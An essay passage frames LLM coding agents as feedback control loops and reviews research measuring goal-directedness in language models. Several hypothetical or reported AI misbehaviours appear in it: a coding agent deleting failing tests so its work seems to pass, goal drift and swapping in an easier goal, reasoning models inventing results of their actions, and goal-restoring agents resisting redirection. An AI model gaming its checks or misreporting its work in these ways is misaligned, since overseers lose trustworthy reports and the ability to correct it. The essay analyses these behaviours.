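Developers now connect language models to tools to build machines that plan and act in a way broadly similar to the imaginary controller that locks the socket. A language model alone only turns one text into another. To make an agent, developers add software that gives the model a task, carries out the actions specified in its output and adds the results to its next input. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026) lists the functions of this software as planning, memory, tool use, observation and stopping. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) describes a typical cycle in which the agent receives a goal as text, acts, observes what happened and plans again.

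Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, argue that this is the feedback loop of classical cybernetics. At each step the model reads its context c, the text collected so far, and chooses an action a with probability π(a | c). The action produces an observation o, and the software updates the context:

new c = f(c, a, o)

The observation is the feedback signal, and the model's policy π is the regulator.

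### A coding task as a control loop

After the visitor set a Celsius dial to 68, suppose the thermostat's manufacturer asks a coding agent to make the heating app accept Fahrenheit "without changing anything for people who use Celsius". The app has 40 automatic tests, three of them new ones for this feature, which fail at first. The agent reads the code and adds a conversion:

celsius = fahrenheit − 32 × 5/9

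The agent runs the tests, and the three new ones still fail. In the first, the function converts 68 °F to 50.2 °C instead of 20 °C, because the computer multiplies before it subtracts. The agent puts brackets around "fahrenheit − 32", runs the tests again, finds that all 40 pass, and stops.

| Part of the loop | Heated room | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Set point | 20 on the dial | The written request, which the tests partly express |
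| Controlled variable | Room temperature | What the app does |
| Sensor | Thermometer | Test run |
| Error | Degrees below 20 | Failing tests and their messages |
| Controller | u = 0.5(20 − T) | Language model |
| Actuator | Heater | Tool that edits files |
| Disturbance | Cold front | A colleague's change to the same files |

The core of this comparison comes from Wang and colleagues, who treat the code as the thing being controlled and the list of passed and failed tests as the feedback.

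The heater's controller multiplies its error by a constant, whereas the coding agent used the error as evidence of what was wrong with the formula. A controller like the heater's might subtract the excess of 30.2 from every answer the app gives, which would correct the result for 68 °F but turn 50 °F into 2 °C instead of 10 °C.

### Where the likeness ends

Unlike a thermostat, which calculates its command from its sensor reading, a language model can ignore feedback. Wang and colleagues use the term "feedback blindness" for when an agent adds test results to its context and then produces its previous plan again. The loop is then open in effect, although it looks closed. They recommend software that rejects any edit after a failed test unless the agent first writes down which test failed, why, and how it plans to fix it. That should help, although an agent could write a sound diagnosis and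 still make an edit that has little to do with it.

The target can also change while the loop runs. A thermostat's dial still reads 20 after a year of use, but a coding agent has to keep interpreting its target from a written request. Over hundreds of edits, that request becomes a small part of a long context, and the agent may start working only to make the next test pass. For example, it might store every temperature in Fahrenheit. All 40 tests could pass, but a Celsius user's saved setting of 20 would then be read as 20 °F, or about −7 °C.

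Wang and colleagues call this goal drift. To counter it, they show the model the original request again every 20 to 50 steps, with a list of what is done, what remains and what is still failing. If the list of failures stops shrinking, a slower outer loop revises the goal or asks a person. They base the two loops on Ashby's work, but the switch in Ashby's homeostat changed only how the machine responded, not where its magnets were supposed to rest. An outer loop that can rewrite the goal might succeed by switching to an easier one, which is a good reason to involve a person.

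A coding agent may also be able to change the tests that serve as its sensor. The heated room's controller can change its sensor's reading only by changing the room's temperature, but a coding agent with permission to edit every file can delete the three failing tests, which reduces its measured error to zero just as correcting the formula would. Whether it does so depends partly on whether it interprets its task as adding a feature or getting the tests to pass.

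The agent also has far more possible responses. Ashby's law of requisite variety, which Wang and colleagues apply to agents, limits what a regulator can achieve with few responses. If variety, V, is the logarithm of the number of possible states, then V(outcomes) is at least V(disturbances) − V(responses). For example, if 16 faults each need a different remedy and the regulator has only four remedies, at least four different outcomes remain. A thermostat can only supply more or less heat, whereas a coding agent can combine a few tools in many sequences, though one that can only edit text still can't install a missing library.

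Finally, an agent can plan. Wang and colleagues suggest that it should predict the result of a destructive action before taking it. Users rely on planning because they don't want to specify every step. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) gives the example of a driverless taxi, which would be of little use if passengers had to specify its every action. An agent that chooses its own steps by predicting their results meets two premises of the risk argument that the thermostat did not meet.

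### Tomasello's comparison

The psychologist Michael Tomasello considers a thermostat closer to being an agent than a language model is. *Agency and Intentionality* (Tomasello, 2025) describes some organisms as feedback control systems that pursue goals, decide how best to pursue them and monitor whether their behaviour is working. *The Evolution of Agency* traces four types of agency through the ancestors of humans: goal-directed in early vertebrates, intentional in early mammals, rational in early apes and shared in early humans.

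Tomasello wrote about AI in *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents* (2025). According to a summary in Orange Pill Wiki's *Goal-Directed Agency*, Tomasello argues that a thermostat has the simplest kind of agency because it has a target, perceives the temperature, compares the two and acts without being asked, whereas a language model only responds to prompts. On this view, agency depends on how a system is organised, not on how sophisticated it is.

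*Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) similarly compares a thermostat with a language model. According to the paper, a thermostat has a sensor, a switch and a very simple world model (turning on the switch warms the room), whereas a language model is only a world model until something connects it to the world.

This seems right about a model that answers a single question, since it gets no feedback on whether the answer worked. But the coding agent has every part on Tomasello's list, and it is not an unusual case. Wang and colleagues describe agents that act over thousands of reasoning steps. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, notes that current agents call tools, revise plans, check progress against goals and continue until the task seems complete. Such agents are goal-directed by the thermostat standard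 even if their weights never change, because they receive feedback through the context. According to the wiki, Tomasello allows for this possibility in AI systems that can perceive and act. The contrast with the thermostat therefore applies only to a language model outside a loop.

*Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) reports another objection from critics, that these systems have no goals independent of their prompts. A thermostat also has no target independent of its dial, so someone who accepts the thermostat as an agent can't reject the coding agent for this reason.

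A better contrast is that the thermostat runs continuously and responds whenever the room cools, while most agents, as Ferreira observes, start work only on request, after an event or at a scheduled time. Developers could narrow this gap by leaving an agent running to watch the app's tests and fix whatever fails.

### Using the abilities one has

A system in a loop may pursue its goal half-heartedly. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". Their score compares three results:

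GD = (R − R₀)/(R* − R₀)

R is how well the model does on average, R₀ is how well random choices would do, and R* is how well the model would do if it made full use of its abilities. A score of 1 means the model makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance. A weak model can do a task badly and still score 1 if it does as well as it can.

To estimate R*, the researchers split each task into parts, tested the model on each part separately, and simulated how well it would do on the whole task if it performed each part as well as it had in those tests. The tasks involve stacking simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall. A model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height.

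| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Build the tallest possible tower from two blocks of unknown height | Estimating a height |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Listing arrangements, evaluating them, choosing the best |
| Plan and execute | Make the same division and build it, with a 20% chance that an action goes wrong and a 20% chance of a distracting passage from Wikipedia | The same three, plus building a requested arrangement |
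| Combined | Do all of this with blocks of unknown height | All of these |

Suppose there are four blocks. Two picked at random total 15 cm on average, and the tallest two total 17 cm. If a model measures well enough to average 16.8 cm but averages only 16.2 cm, its score is its actual gain over random picking divided by the gain its measuring ability allows, which is 1.2/1.8, or 0.67.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025: Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash; OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o; and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model did every task, and every part of a task, 30 times with three, four and five blocks. Most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and the models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks.

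The most common shortcoming was that models measured too little. Every model took fewer readings of each block when measuring height was only the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and went ahead without doing so. The readings are noisy, so with one reading each of a 9 cm block and an 8 cm block, the shorter one has about a 20% chance of appearing taller. Averaging nine readings of each would reduce that chance to 0.6%.

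Other results also showed a gap between what the models could do and what they did. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a requested arrangement, but did no better than other models when it also had to work out the arrangement. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it performed well below what its abilities allowed. Conversation length doesn't seem to be the main cause of the gap, because the Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation.

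The models are now old, and the researchers left out reasoning models because these often invented the results of their own actions. The score also covers only the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained a model to finish quickly or keep its answers short, so a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing one of those goals instead. A low score therefore doesn't show that a system lacks goals.

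### Why a thermostat gets full marks

A thermostat scores very well by this definition. The on-off thermostat whose sensor is right 90% of the time, in a room that is too cold half the time, averages 0.8 if each correct command earns +1 and each wrong one −1. No policy that relies on that sensor can do better, and random switching averages 0. The thermostat's goal-directedness is therefore 0.8/0.8, or 1, the same as for a thermostat with a perfect sensor. Maximum entropy goal-directedness gave the two devices different scores because it does not adjust for ability.

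The thermostat scores 1 because it has no other task to save effort for, no preference for finishing early, and no ability that it could leave unused. The score distinguishes what a language model can do from what it does, but a thermostat does nearly everything it can. A high score can therefore mean either that a system applies wide abilities to its task or that it has hardly any abilities to apply.

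For more complex devices, someone has to decide what counts as an ability. On a −5 °C day, the proportional controller leaves the room at 18.44 °C, 1.56 degrees below its set point. If the controller's only ability is to follow its rule, it does as well as it can and scores 1. But the heater could hold 20 °C by running at 83% power. If that counts as an ability, and each degree of error loses one point, the score drops to (10 − 1.56)/10, or 0.84, because random settings would average half power and leave the room near 10 °C, about 10 degrees below the set point.

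The definition also doesn't work for a thermostat with an unplugged heater. The thermostat's best possible performance is then no better than random switching, so the formula divides zero by zero. The undefined result avoids the misleading score of 0 that the maximum entropy measure gives, but it still doesn't show whether the thermostat has a goal.

Everitt and colleagues describe excessive goal-directedness as a prerequisite for an AI using unsafe means towards a longer-term goal. It isn't sufficient, because a thermostat can use all its capabilities and still only be able to switch a heater.

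### A useless key

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examined both the behaviour and the internal representations of GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model. The model saw a whole grid as text, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and chose one move at a time towards a goal square. All of its moves were optimal on grids without walls, but only 67% were optimal on the most maze-like grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference to its performance.

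When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In another grid, which had two equally short routes, it picked up a useless key on one of them 67% of the time. The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. The trained policy that collected shields in places with no monsters behaved in much the same way, but the language model also had a stated goal, which it reached in 99% of runs on the grid without the door and 71% on the grid with two routes.

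The researchers also trained small networks to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The best of these identified about 70% of the squares correctly and located the model and the goal approximately. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58% on average were right on the reconstructed one. Some of these matches could be chance, since one or two of the four moves are usually right on any map. Still, this suggests that many errors came from an inaccurate internal representation of the grid and not from a failure to pursue the goal. A thermostat makes the same kind of error when a candle under its sensor causes a false reading of the room's temperature.

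The researchers found traces of a target in the model's internal activity, but no convenient way to use them to control the model. When they replaced parts of that activity with activity from a grid where the goal or the agent had moved, the model's choices changed only if they made the replacement in every layer at once.

### Two scales from 2026

Some writers treat a thermostat's goal-directedness as a matter of degree. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, a 2022 paper on biology, calls simple homeostatic circuits a candidate for the "hydrogen atom" of goal-directed activity, because complex goals must have evolved from minimal ones. Two proposals from 2026 add criteria for distinguishing systems on such a scale.

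*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* covers simple dynamical systems, organisms and language models, and proposes intervening on a mechanism to test whether it really stores and stabilises information about a goal or only appears to. The marble stores no such information. The thermostat stores a target, as anyone can confirm by turning the dial, but does nothing to stabilise it. If someone knocks the dial to 28, it stays there. The coding agent stores its goal as text, and software stabilises that goal by repeatedly restoring the original request. By this criterion the coding agent ranks above the thermostat, which matters for safety because a system that restores its goal can be harder to redirect.

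According to Ferreira, a system must have at least some of each of five elements to be an agent, and it is more of an agent the more fully it has them. The table applies these elements to the thermostat and the coding agent.

| Element | Thermostat | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | One temperature | Files, messages and test results |
| Intent | A set point, at most | The request and its current plan |
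| Weighing what matters now | None | Which failure to deal with first, and whether a fix is worth its side effects |
| Constraint on what it may do | Only the heater's physical limits | Permissions and instructions |
| Feedback | Changes its command | Changes its actions and its plan |

The thermostat falls below the minimum because it has only one target and no others to weigh it against. Ferreira's example is an assistant that receives a warning from work, messages about a school event and an alert that its user has sat still for hours. The work warning normally takes priority, but not if the messages say that a child is on the way to hospital. Feedback explains how a system pursues an active target, but not which of several targets should become active.

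This may not give a sharp boundary. A thermostat that lets the room cool slightly when electricity is expensive weighs comfort against cost, if only by a fixed formula. If that counts as weighing "in part", a small addition gives the controller the element it most obviously lacked. If it doesn't, Ferreira needs to explain how much judgement is enough, and the same question arises for a language model that has learned its priorities from training.
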